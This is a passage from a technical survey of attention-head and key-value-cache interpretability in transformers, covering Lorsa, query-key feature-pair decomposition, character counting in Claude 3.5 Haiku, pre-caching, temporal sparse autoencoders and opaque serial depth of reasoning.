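Restricting each head to one output direction also splits an induction head that can copy any word into many separate units, such as one for "you" and one for surnames, although a single rule might describe the head better. Luger and colleagues also find this problem in attention-output SAEs and multi-token transcoders.

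Lorsa can still fill a gap in attribution graphs, where an attention step is otherwise hidden inside an edge between two MLP features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents "complete replacement models", which combine Lorsa with MLP transcoders. They come from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which also developed Lorsa. Neuronpedia, an interpretability site, can use them to generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which each active Lorsa head has its own node. Explaining why a head attended to a particular token still requires decomposing its query and key.

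### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the question that frozen attention patterns leave open. Ignoring position and normalisation, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W x_j, with W = W_QᵀW_K.

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. If an SAE writes x_i as a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ and x_j as c₁g₁ + c₂g₂, plus biases and errors, the score becomes

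a₁c₁(f₁ᵀWg₁) + a₁c₂(f₁ᵀWg₂) + a₂c₁(f₂ᵀWg₁) + a₂c₂(f₂ᵀWg₂) + terms with a bias or an error.

One of their prompts mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". The final "Mary" supplies the query and "Sue" supplies the key. The features below come from their analysis, but the numbers are invented:

| | Key: "token after Mary", activation 1.5 | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 2 |
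|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary", activation 2 | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Query: "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 1 | 1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 |

These four terms add up to 5.0, of which 4.5 comes from two separate matches, one on the word "Mary" and one on the kind of name. Kamath and colleagues found the same arrangement in Haiku, where both matches contributed and the mixed terms were weak. They also found several other interactions, including a general tendency to attend to names. With 100 active features at each position, there would be 10,000 pairs, so researchers read only the largest terms.

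The expansion explains the score but not the final attention weight. If another token also had a high score, the softmax would give "Sue" less weight, even though every number in the table would stay the same. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing tokens matter.

They also needed to know which heads to examine. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance between two layers, so they trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then splits into one contribution per head. The drawback is that steps through MLPs lose the linearity that transcoders give them.

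The method explains Haiku's answer to the "Aunt Sally" prompt, for which earlier graphs showed only that the answer came from the first "Sally". The important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the heads. When they froze the other heads' patterns, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, so some of the other heads probably compensate when the first ones stop attending.

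A comparison like the one between brackets described earlier also occurs in a real model. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. The heads then write features for a plausible or a discordant statement. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. An SAE above these heads would contain the verdict but no unit for the comparison.

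Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The heads that detect clashes began to attend to "banana", the heads that detect matches attended to it less, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

The method can't trace computation that the dictionary fails to capture. On the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it showed that heads attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature. But the dictionary's errors hid the inputs from other tokens that produce this feature, so the method only partly explains how Haiku recognises 1945 as the right year.

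### Reading features from a head's own weights

Researchers can also look for the relevant directions in the weights themselves, without training a dictionary. Singular value decomposition splits W into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, each with a strength σ_k:

score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

Each term is large only if the query position contains u_k and the key position contains v_k. The u vectors are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors, but features in superposition overlap, so there is no obvious reason for these vectors to match the features.

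In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when this alignment occurs. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with a head that had to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the two features lined up with the head's first pair of singular vectors and were perpendicular to all the others. They also proved that for a single pair of features, the alignment is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions. In a larger toy model, 20 pairs lined up at once.

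Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the paper tested a prediction. If singular vectors match features, a few terms in the sum should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. The paper examined heads in Pythia-160M that other researchers had already linked to sentences like the one about John and Mary. One to four singular vectors were typically enough, although each head has 64 dimensions. The effect disappeared when the singular vectors were randomly rotated, so it didn't come from a few large singular values.

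This count is somewhat generous, because it uses the smallest set of terms whose sum is at least the total. If the terms are 3, 1, −1 and −1, the total is 2 and the first term alone is enough, even though the others also change the total. The language-model tests cover only one task, and only heads already known to take part in it.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They split a head's query-key space into interpretable low-dimensional parts, and a query and key score highly when their features align within one of these parts. These findings are compatible with Lorsa's need for full-sized queries and keys, because a head may use only a few directions on any one prompt and different ones on the next.

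### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) gives the most detailed account of attention heads sharing a function. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum". With the space and the full stop, the word would take up ten characters, so Haiku predicts a line break. To do this, Haiku must compute how many characters the line contains, although it receives only tokens.

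Gurnee and colleagues began with an attribution graph built from a crosscoder with 10 million features. The graph contained features for the length of the current line, the width of the previous line and the distance to the limit. Ten features tracked the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters.

These features mark points along a continuous curve. The average residual-stream vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space that captures 95% of their variance. Removing this space in an early layer strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Haiku ended the line.

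In principle, one attention head could count the characters in a short line. Suppose it gives each token since the last line break a weight of 0.1 and gives the line break the remaining weight. Each token's value is its length in characters, and the line break's value is 0. Tokens of 4, 5 and 3 characters then produce 0.1 × (4 + 5 + 3) = 1.2, which is proportional to the correct count of 12. Attention weights sum to 1, so this method fails beyond ten tokens. It also represents the count as a distance along a single direction, where 150 different counts would be either too close together to distinguish or too far apart for the model's normalisation layers to preserve.

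Haiku spreads the work over many heads instead. One head in the first layer attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, while writing an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. It then shifts its attention to recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, it writes an estimate of about 40, which it adjusts if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. This head's output alone would make it hard to distinguish a line of 12 tokens from one of 20. Other heads shift their attention at different points. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line in activation space, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together.

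Five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads from the first two layers explain 97%. Heads in the second layer read the first layer's estimate and refine it. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

A second group of heads compares the count with the line width. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's QK circuit rotates them so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but other heads use different offsets, and together the heads distinguish all the distances that matter.

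The counting heads in the first layer are a clear case of joint formation, which the crosscoder experiments left undecided. Heads in the same layer can't receive each other's outputs, so they work in parallel, and each contributes information the others lack. Luger and colleagues still don't count these heads as an example of attention superposition, because each head is interpretable on its own.

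The features were essential for finding all this. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and patching without features, and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they hadn't separated the character count from the line width, or expected the width to appear only at line breaks. But dozens of the features seemed only vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only in tests on artificial text. The features also described the count once it was in the residual stream, but not how the heads had built it or how other heads rotated it. Finding that out took a separate analysis of each head's weights. The crosscoder's features read the residual stream one layer at a time, so a good SAE on the right layer would probably have found similar ones and left out the same steps.

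Some counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes, so Gurnee and colleagues expected that inserting it would disrupt Haiku's prediction of a line break. It did when they added it to the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. They then tried 180 two-character sequences. Most had only a moderate effect, and the ones that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

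Other models may not count this way. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested open models on the same task and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### How much of attention is still unexplained

Researchers disagree about how common attention superposition is. Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence for it in 2025. A year later, Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2025 update, wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. Both statements can be true because the 2025 evidence is statistical, while Luger and colleagues require a function that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are considered together. Bushnaq and colleagues found something close to this in a small model, where several heads share a query and key pair for recent tokens, but each of those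 heads shows part of the same simple behaviour.

The best available figure for what heads write comes from Lorsa, which leaves about 11% of the variance in attention outputs unexplained. This rises only to 12.4% if Lorsa keeps the original queries and keys, so learning new attention patterns contributes little to the fit. Lorsa's errors correlate with those of SAEs trained on the same layer, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same content.

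Attention patterns are harder to reconstruct. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild them from matched pairs of query and key features, with one direction on each side. They struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 while using far fewer features than a head has dimensions. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help. Pairs with several dimensions on each side may work better, but they are harder to interpret.

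Even a single edge in an attribution graph can involve many attention heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer tokens. On average across ten graphs, the resulting sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. In one case it needed five heads where the original needed more than forty. The sparse model is easier to explain, but the original model's computation is still spread across many heads.

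No one has published an estimate of the share of heads that researchers understand across all kinds of text, but the case studies in *HeadVis* suggest that it is small. The head that links the two parts of a year does so strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor its feature pairs had revealed. Luger and colleagues have also examined only single pairs of tokens so far, an approach that would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B".

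Another head in Haiku attends to items that don't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. Its behaviour was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

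## Information held at earlier tokens and in the key-value cache

In the passage about Zambia, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku read features for the country at the word "a", where an earlier head had written them. Transformers routinely compute something at one token and keep the result in the cache, and may use it hundreds of tokens later. A per-layer dictionary can have a unit for the stored feature, but the unit doesn't show which later tokens, if any, will use the feature.

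### From "Lyon" to a token 500 places later

Suppose a story begins with "Marie lives in Lyon" and 500 tokens later reaches "she answered in". If the MLP in layer 8 of a 40-layer model adds a "France" feature at "Lyon", the cache entries for "Lyon" in layers 9 to 40 can contain transformed copies of that feature. At "in", an attention head in layer 15 can read one of these copies, and later layers can use it to predict "French".

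The vectors at the tokens between "Lyon" and "in" don't need to contain "France", so an SAE could show the feature at those two tokens and nowhere between them. Someone who checked only token 300 would conclude that the model had lost the information about the country, although heads in layer 9 and above could still retrieve it.

### How much the cache holds

For each token, a model with ordinary attention stores

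2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension

numbers, where the 2 stands for keys and values. *AttSVD* (2026) gives the sizes for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba: 36 layers, eight key-value heads per layer and 128 dimensions per head. That makes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers per token. The model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a token's cache entry is 18 times as wide as the vector that any one layer reads. At 16 bits per number, a text of 32,768 tokens fills 4.5 gibibytes, which is also what *AttSVD* measured.

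Sampling a token from a vocabulary of about 152,000 entries conveys at most log₂(152,000) ≈ 17 bits, while the token's cache entry takes up about 1.2 million bits of storage.

The size of the cache is only an upper limit on the information it holds. The cache is computed from the text and the weights, so it contains no information beyond them, but it stores the results of computation already done. *KV-PRM* (2026) estimates how much text it would take to write those results out. If features are linear directions, each cached position needs at least on the order of d/log|V| tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size. Taking d to be the width of the residual stream, this is roughly 240 tokens for Qwen3-8B, though the bound doesn't specify the constant factor.

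Later tokens can also read only part of the information at each layer. In Qwen3-8B, linear maps compute one layer's keys and values, 2,048 numbers in total, from a vector of 4,096. At least half of the directions in that vector are therefore unavailable to later tokens at that layer, although they may be available at another.

The formula doesn't fit every model. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes multi-head latent attention, which caches one compressed vector per token and reconstructs every head's keys and values from it.

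### Preparation or by-product

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why a vector at "Lyon" should hold anything useful 500 tokens later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes some features because they will help predict later tokens, even though they don't help predict the next one. In the breadcrumbs account, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. A "France" feature at "Lyon" could be a breadcrumb, since "Lyon, France" is a common phrase.

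Pre-caching requires no foresight from the model. Training minimises the sum of the losses at all positions, and a later loss depends on earlier vectors through attention. If θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j for the loss at position j, the gradient is

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

The terms with j > i adjust the computation at one token to benefit later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier tokens, but it never learns to compute anything for later ones.

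They first tried this on a task where preparation should matter. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. The model has to output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions if it is on. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. Without preparation, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once. Ordinary models had normalised errors between 0.003 and 0.096, and probes found the stored sines. Myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary model prepared the sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of them (0.99¹⁰) were never needed.

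The results were different on ordinary text. With the architecture of GPT-2, the ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, while a model that could see only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier tokens. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but did worse later. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of the information small models leave for later tokens. But the gap between the ordinary and myopic models grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. All these texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiments provide little evidence about information used thousands of tokens later.

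### A third explanation, and newer tests

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add an explanation that they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps at some positions, the model will tend to compute it at others where it has no use. Finding a feature that doesn't help predict the next token therefore doesn't prove that the model is pre-caching.

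They split each training step into a direct, a pre-cached and a shared part, and measured how far each part moved a feature towards its final form. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, they looked at squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The direct part contributed nothing detectable to the model's representation of these squares. The pre-cached part (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 3.05) and the shared part (2.93 to 9.91) both contributed, and the shared part probably contributed more.

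Some circuits can't form without pre-caching. An induction head needs an earlier attention layer to record the preceding token at each position. Rofin and colleagues built a toy task in which the model had to work out which tokens most often followed "A". Recording that the preceding token was "A" didn't help predict the random tokens in the first half of the text, and myopic models never learned the task.

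On simple children's stories, small ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and myopic ones 3.29, a gap more than six times as large as in GPT-2. The two experiments used different models, texts and methods. Wu and colleagues still let later tokens train the weights that turn earlier vectors into keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues also blocked that. Some of the larger gap may therefore come from a poorer ability to read the past rather than from a lack of preparation. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. A feature for how far into the story a token came did partly depend on pre-caching.

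For Gemma 2 2B, which is too expensive to retrain this way, they removed SAE features at one token and compared the effects on later predictions:

Q = (total change in all predictions after the next one) / (change in the next prediction),

with changes measured as KL divergence. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and each of the following 30 by 0.01, then Q = 0.30/0.02 = 15. Features with very high or very low Q were disproportionately related to code and other formal text. The ratio approximates only the training pressures near the finished model, but it adds something that an ordinary feature label lacks, namely when the feature has its effect.

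Rofin and colleagues also fitted linear maps that predict a token up to five places ahead from a single vector. Features with high Q contributed less to these predictions than other features. The ability to predict an upcoming token from a vector is therefore weak evidence that the model stored it there for later use.

The same caution applies to rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of more than ten sizes on rhyming couplets. In all three families, a probe at the line break could read information about the coming rhyme, and the signal grew stronger with scale. But patching the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma 3 27B. In the others, the rhyme still depended on the word it had to match. In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from that word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads account for about 90% of this transfer.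 The Gemma 3 27B result is good evidence that a model can store information at one token and use it at another, but the study also shows how often a probe finds information that the model doesn't use.

How far ahead a model prepares probably also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on artificial grammars held information mostly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held information about much later tokens.

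### The same fact in two formats

Suppose a story says that Alice is tall and then that Bob is funny. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that a model can hold Alice's trait in one format at her tokens and in a different format at Bob's.

They wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or curiosity. Bogdan and Lindsey took the residual stream at the full stop of each sentence, from layer 45 of the 64 in Qwen3-32B, and trained a probe to predict the traits of all characters described so far. The probe consists of several linear classifiers, called slots. For character e at position t it computes

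softmax( Σ_k α_k(e, t) · W_kᵀ h_t ),

where h_t is the activation, W_k holds the weights of slot k, and the learned routing weights α_k(e, t) add up to one. The probe can thus use one direction for "patient" at a character's own tokens and another at later tokens.

With one slot, the probe was right 29.7% of the time on average, compared with about 7% for guessing. Two slots raised this to 47.0% and four to 56.3%, and further slots added little. Though training didn't assign slots to characters, one slot specialised in the character under description and another in the character just before. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). The two formats also arranged the 15 traits differently relative to one another, so the second wasn't a rotated copy of the first. Characters further back were hard to read, except for the first one in the list. Adding slots also helped in Qwen3-0.6B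 and Llama 3.3 70B.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested what the model does with the two formats. They used short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and changed the activations either at Alice's tokens or at Bob's:

| Question | Changing Alice's trait or name at her own tokens | Changing it at Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | large effect | clear effect, mostly through keys |
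| Do neighbours have opposite traits? | no clear effect | clear effect, through MLPs |
| Is anyone tall? | clear effect | almost none |
| What is the tall character called? | clear effect | almost none |

To answer the last two questions, which explicitly concern a fact about one character, attention heads read from that character's own tokens, where the fact is in the current-entity format. The model doesn't use the copy of Alice's trait at Bob's tokens for these questions, although a probe can read it there. The copy matters only for questions that relate neighbours. A head can find who came after Alice by attending to a token that carries "the previous character is Alice", and the MLPs at Bob's tokens can detect a conflict by comparing his trait with hers.

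The tests used artificial lists, mostly in one model, and didn't let it reason in writing before answering. But the results fit with a surprising weakness that Bogdan and Lindsey found. They gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and asked about one of the four pairings. "Food" has to be linked to two people with two different verbs, and Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Much larger open models also made regular mistakes, but most models were nearly perfect when each pairing had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the comparison, mostly succeeded, but nobody knows how. They might store both pairings at "food", or they might store one of them at the full stop instead.

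### What a search at one position can miss

A probe trained on characters' own tokens would probably miss Alice's height at Bob's tokens, because it lies along a different direction there. A probe trained on the right direction would find it, but removing it there wouldn't change the answer to "Is anyone tall?". A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use Alice's height for this question, when the model reads it from elsewhere.

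An SAE that reads all positions could learn one feature for "this character is tall" and another for "the previous character is tall". These would be two unrelated units in the SAE, and the second would be hard to label. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text around its strongest activations, as Bogdan and Lindsey point out. For the second feature, that text would describe the current character, and the only thing the examples had in common, a tall previous character, would appear a few sentences earlier.

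A better search would change the fact in the prompt, record which positions change, and then patch them one at a time while asking several kinds of question. Several kinds are needed because the copy at Bob's tokens would look useless if the researcher asked only who is tall, and important if they asked only who came after Alice. That copy is available to some processes and not to others, so finding a fact at a position doesn't show that the model broadcasts it from there.

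### Dictionaries that compare neighbouring tokens

Newer dictionaries use the order of the tokens that ordinary SAE training throws away. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* starts from the idea that the topic of a text changes slowly while its syntax changes from word to word. It reserves 20% of the features for slow, high-level content. These features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the full set then has to reconstruct it too. A third term in the loss compares neighbouring tokens. In its basic form, for text i in a batch,

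contrast = −log [ exp(s(z_i, z_i′)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_i, z_j′)) ],

where z_i is the high-level code of a token in text i, z_j′ is the code of the preceding token in text j, and s is the cosine similarity.

The sum in the denominator prevents the trivial solution in which the high-level features never change. With a batch of two texts, if a token's code has a similarity of 0.9 to its predecessor and 0.1 to the token from the other text, the contrastive loss is about 0.37. If the high-level features never changed, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be about 0.69. To lower the loss, the features have to stay stable within a text and differ between texts.

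The method performs nearly as well as standard designs on the usual measures. On Gemma 2 2B, *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its dictionary explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for two standard designs. Probes on a few of its features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good or slightly worse at identifying parts of speech. The high-level features also worked better for steering the model's output while keeping it coherent. When the researchers joined unrelated texts, the active features mostly switched at the joins, but some kept firing in the next text. Those features may reflect real information left over in the model, which would be hard to notice in an ordinary token-by-token reading.

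There is a trade-off between slow and fast content. On Pythia-160M, comparing a token with a randomly chosen earlier one, instead of the one just before it, raised accuracy on the token's source by 11 percentage points and lowered accuracy on its part of speech by 10. The features' smoothness is weak evidence about the model because the loss rewards it, and the probing and steering results are stronger evidence.

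Training uses pairs of tokens, but the trained encoder still reads one vector at a time. It can detect a topic that each vector encodes, but not whether two brackets match if each bracket's vector encodes only that bracket's type.

Another option is to use a larger unit of text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) is motivated by the observation that concept features in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly. *Beyond Token Scale* works with chunks of text. Averaging could in principle reveal some joint variables. If a round bracket is +1 and a square bracket −1 along the same direction, the average of two brackets is +1 or −1 when they match and 0 when they don't. But the average doesn't show which bracket came first, and the signal from two brackets would be tiny when averaged over a turn of several hundred tokens.

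### Separating old content from new

Lubana and colleagues, whose analysis showed that SAEs assume independent tokens, built a dictionary whose encoder does read the past. Their Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new:

x_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t)

loss = average over tokens of ‖x_t − D(p_t + n_t)‖² + λR(n_t)

The dictionary computes the code p_t with its own small attention layer, which uses x_t as the query and all earlier activations as keys. The novel code n_t is an ordinary sparse code for the part of x_t that p_t doesn't capture. The sparsity penalty R applies only to n_t, so the method no longer assumes that all content is independent from token to token, only that new content is.

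They also give a geometric reason for such a split. If activations vary in at least as many dimensions as an SAE has active features, the SAE must sometimes use different sets of features for almost identical activations. Activations take up more dimensions as a text goes on, so a fixed number of active features becomes less adequate.

On Gemma 2 2B, Lubana and colleagues found that their method reconstructed activations about as well as the best ordinary SAE. Its normalised error was 0.139 against 0.152 on stories, the same on web text, and slightly worse on code. The two parts did different work. The researchers separated the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing signals and compared each with the codes, on a scale where 1 means that the codes and the signal have the same similarity structure:

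| Code | Similarity to slow signal | Similarity to fast signal |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Ordinary SAEs capture some slow content, but they mix it with fast content, which they favour. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if both tokens came from the same event, while the SAE codes of any two tokens generally had little similarity.

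The most interesting test used structure that exists only in the context. Lubana and colleagues built a graph whose nodes were ordinary words and gave Gemma a random walk of 500 steps through it. With enough context, Gemma's predictions began to follow the graph. The predictable codes reproduced the graph's layout, while SAE codes did so only partly. When the researchers used the predictable codes to replace the last token's representation with another node's, Gemma's predictions changed as expected for only four of the nine nodes, though none of the other codes allowed such an edit.

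The method has practical problems. In Llama models, the novel part often took over suddenly during training and left the predictable part useless, until Lubana and colleagues changed the rule that selects active features. At layer 26 of Llama, about four fifths of the way up, the novel part explained most of the signal. They suspect this is because late layers discard context that is no longer needed. The predictable code also isn't sparse, so it can't be read as a short list of features.

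It also doesn't show where the old content came from. The dictionary's attention layer learns to predict activations, but it isn't constrained to match the model's own heads. If a text has been about football for a page, the layer can predict the topic whether the model copied it from an earlier token or worked it out again from the current words. To find out which happened, researchers would still have to trace the model's heads or patch the earlier tokens.

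### Decomposing the cache itself

The 2026 methods that decompose keys and values directly come mainly from efforts to save memory. *FAD-KV* (2026) writes every cached key and value as a sparse sum of learned vectors, much as an SAE does with activations. Each head in each layer has one dictionary for keys and another for values, which for Qwen3-8B would mean 2 × 36 × 8 = 576 dictionaries. These dictionaries cover the keys and values that later tokens use, but the limits of per-layer dictionaries are more severe here. The information "France" at the token "Lyon" could appear as hundreds of separate, unconnected entries, and each code still describes a single token. The entries also don't need to mean anything to a person for compression to work.

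*AttSVD* uses the attention in the current prompt to choose a small set of directions for each head. With half the cache, it matched the full cache's average score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, for both Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The number of directions it keeps for each head shows which heads' context compresses well. But the directions are, in the paper's words, "not named concepts". They mix position with content and differ from prompt to prompt.

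Keys seem simpler than values. *SD-Cache* (2026) measured how each head's cached keys and values vary within a document in Qwen3-4B, where each head has 128 dimensions. For a typical head, 43 directions covered 90% of the variance in the keys and 77 covered 90% in the values, compared with 103 for random data of the same size. Keys, which are used to locate tokens, may therefore be easier to decompose than values, which hold the information retrieved from them. Variance is only a rough guide, though, because a direction that varies little can still determine where a head attends.

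*Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (2026) trains a model to predict which keys and values will be useful for later tokens and to keep only those in long-term storage. The model performs well with a much smaller cache, and the entries it keeps show where long-range connections matter. This could help researchers choose which positions to examine first, although it doesn't explain what the entries contain.

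An ordinary SAE can also help researchers interpret the cache without a new dictionary. If a feature has decoder direction d and activation a, it contributes a·W_K d to a head's key and a·W_V d to its value, ignoring normalisation. Researchers can therefore calculate which heads in the next layer could find or copy the "France" feature at "Lyon". If both products are close to zero for every head, later tokens can't get the feature through that layer's attention, even if the SAE shows it clearly. If they are large, the feature is available, but whether a head copies it to a later token depends on that token's query, which the model hasn't yet computed when it processes "Lyon".

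## Reasoning carried in generated text

Later tokens can read a cached result only in layers above the one that produced it. That layer and those below it can use the result only if it affects which token the model writes, because each new token enters at the first layer. This loop, the only one in a standard transformer, lets a model carry out far more steps in a row than it has layers.

### Twelve lookups with six layers

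Suppose a prompt lists twenty numbered cards, each of which names another card, and asks which card comes twelve steps after card 3. The model has six layers and needs two of them to look up a card, so one pass has room for three lookups. By writing down every third card, it can reach the answer in four passes:

| Pass | Starts from | After layer 2 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
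| 1 | 3 | 17 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 2 | 11 |

Once the model has written "12", the second pass can start from card 12 at layer 1. If the model wrote a dot instead, no later pass could use layer 6's result, because there is no higher layer to read it, so every pass would have to start again from card 3.

Extra positions can help even when the model writes no results. Suppose the prompt repeats the list of cards twice. While the model does its first lookup at the last position, it can also compute, at the entries in the first repeat, which card comes two steps after each card. The second lookup can then jump two steps. Doing the same in the second repeat lets the third lookup jump four. One pass now covers 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 steps instead of three, but seven still isn't enough.

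A model with L layers can run a chain of computation through at most L layers between one written token and the next, however many positions the chain crosses. If the model writes n tokens, the chain can run through up to nL layers.

### Opaque serial depth

Layers are an awkward unit of depth, because it isn't obvious what counts as one in a new architecture. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead treat a whole run of the model as one large circuit of simple operations, each on at most two numbers. They mark certain points in the circuit as interpretable, such as the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that avoids these points. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so a slow method doesn't count as deep if a faster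 one exists.

Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so researchers calculate upper bounds on its depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then combine the sums. In an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, the first hidden layer needs 2 steps (a multiplication and a ReLU), the second needs 4 (a multiplication, two steps for the sum and a ReLU), and the output needs 3, for a total of 9. For Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662 steps.

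Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules and give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the width of the residual stream and S the length of the text. With 40 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32,768 tokens, this is 40 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 3,200. Doubling the length of the text adds only 40 steps. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest path through the whole run grows to roughly 3.2 million steps, but the opaque depth stays at about 3,200.

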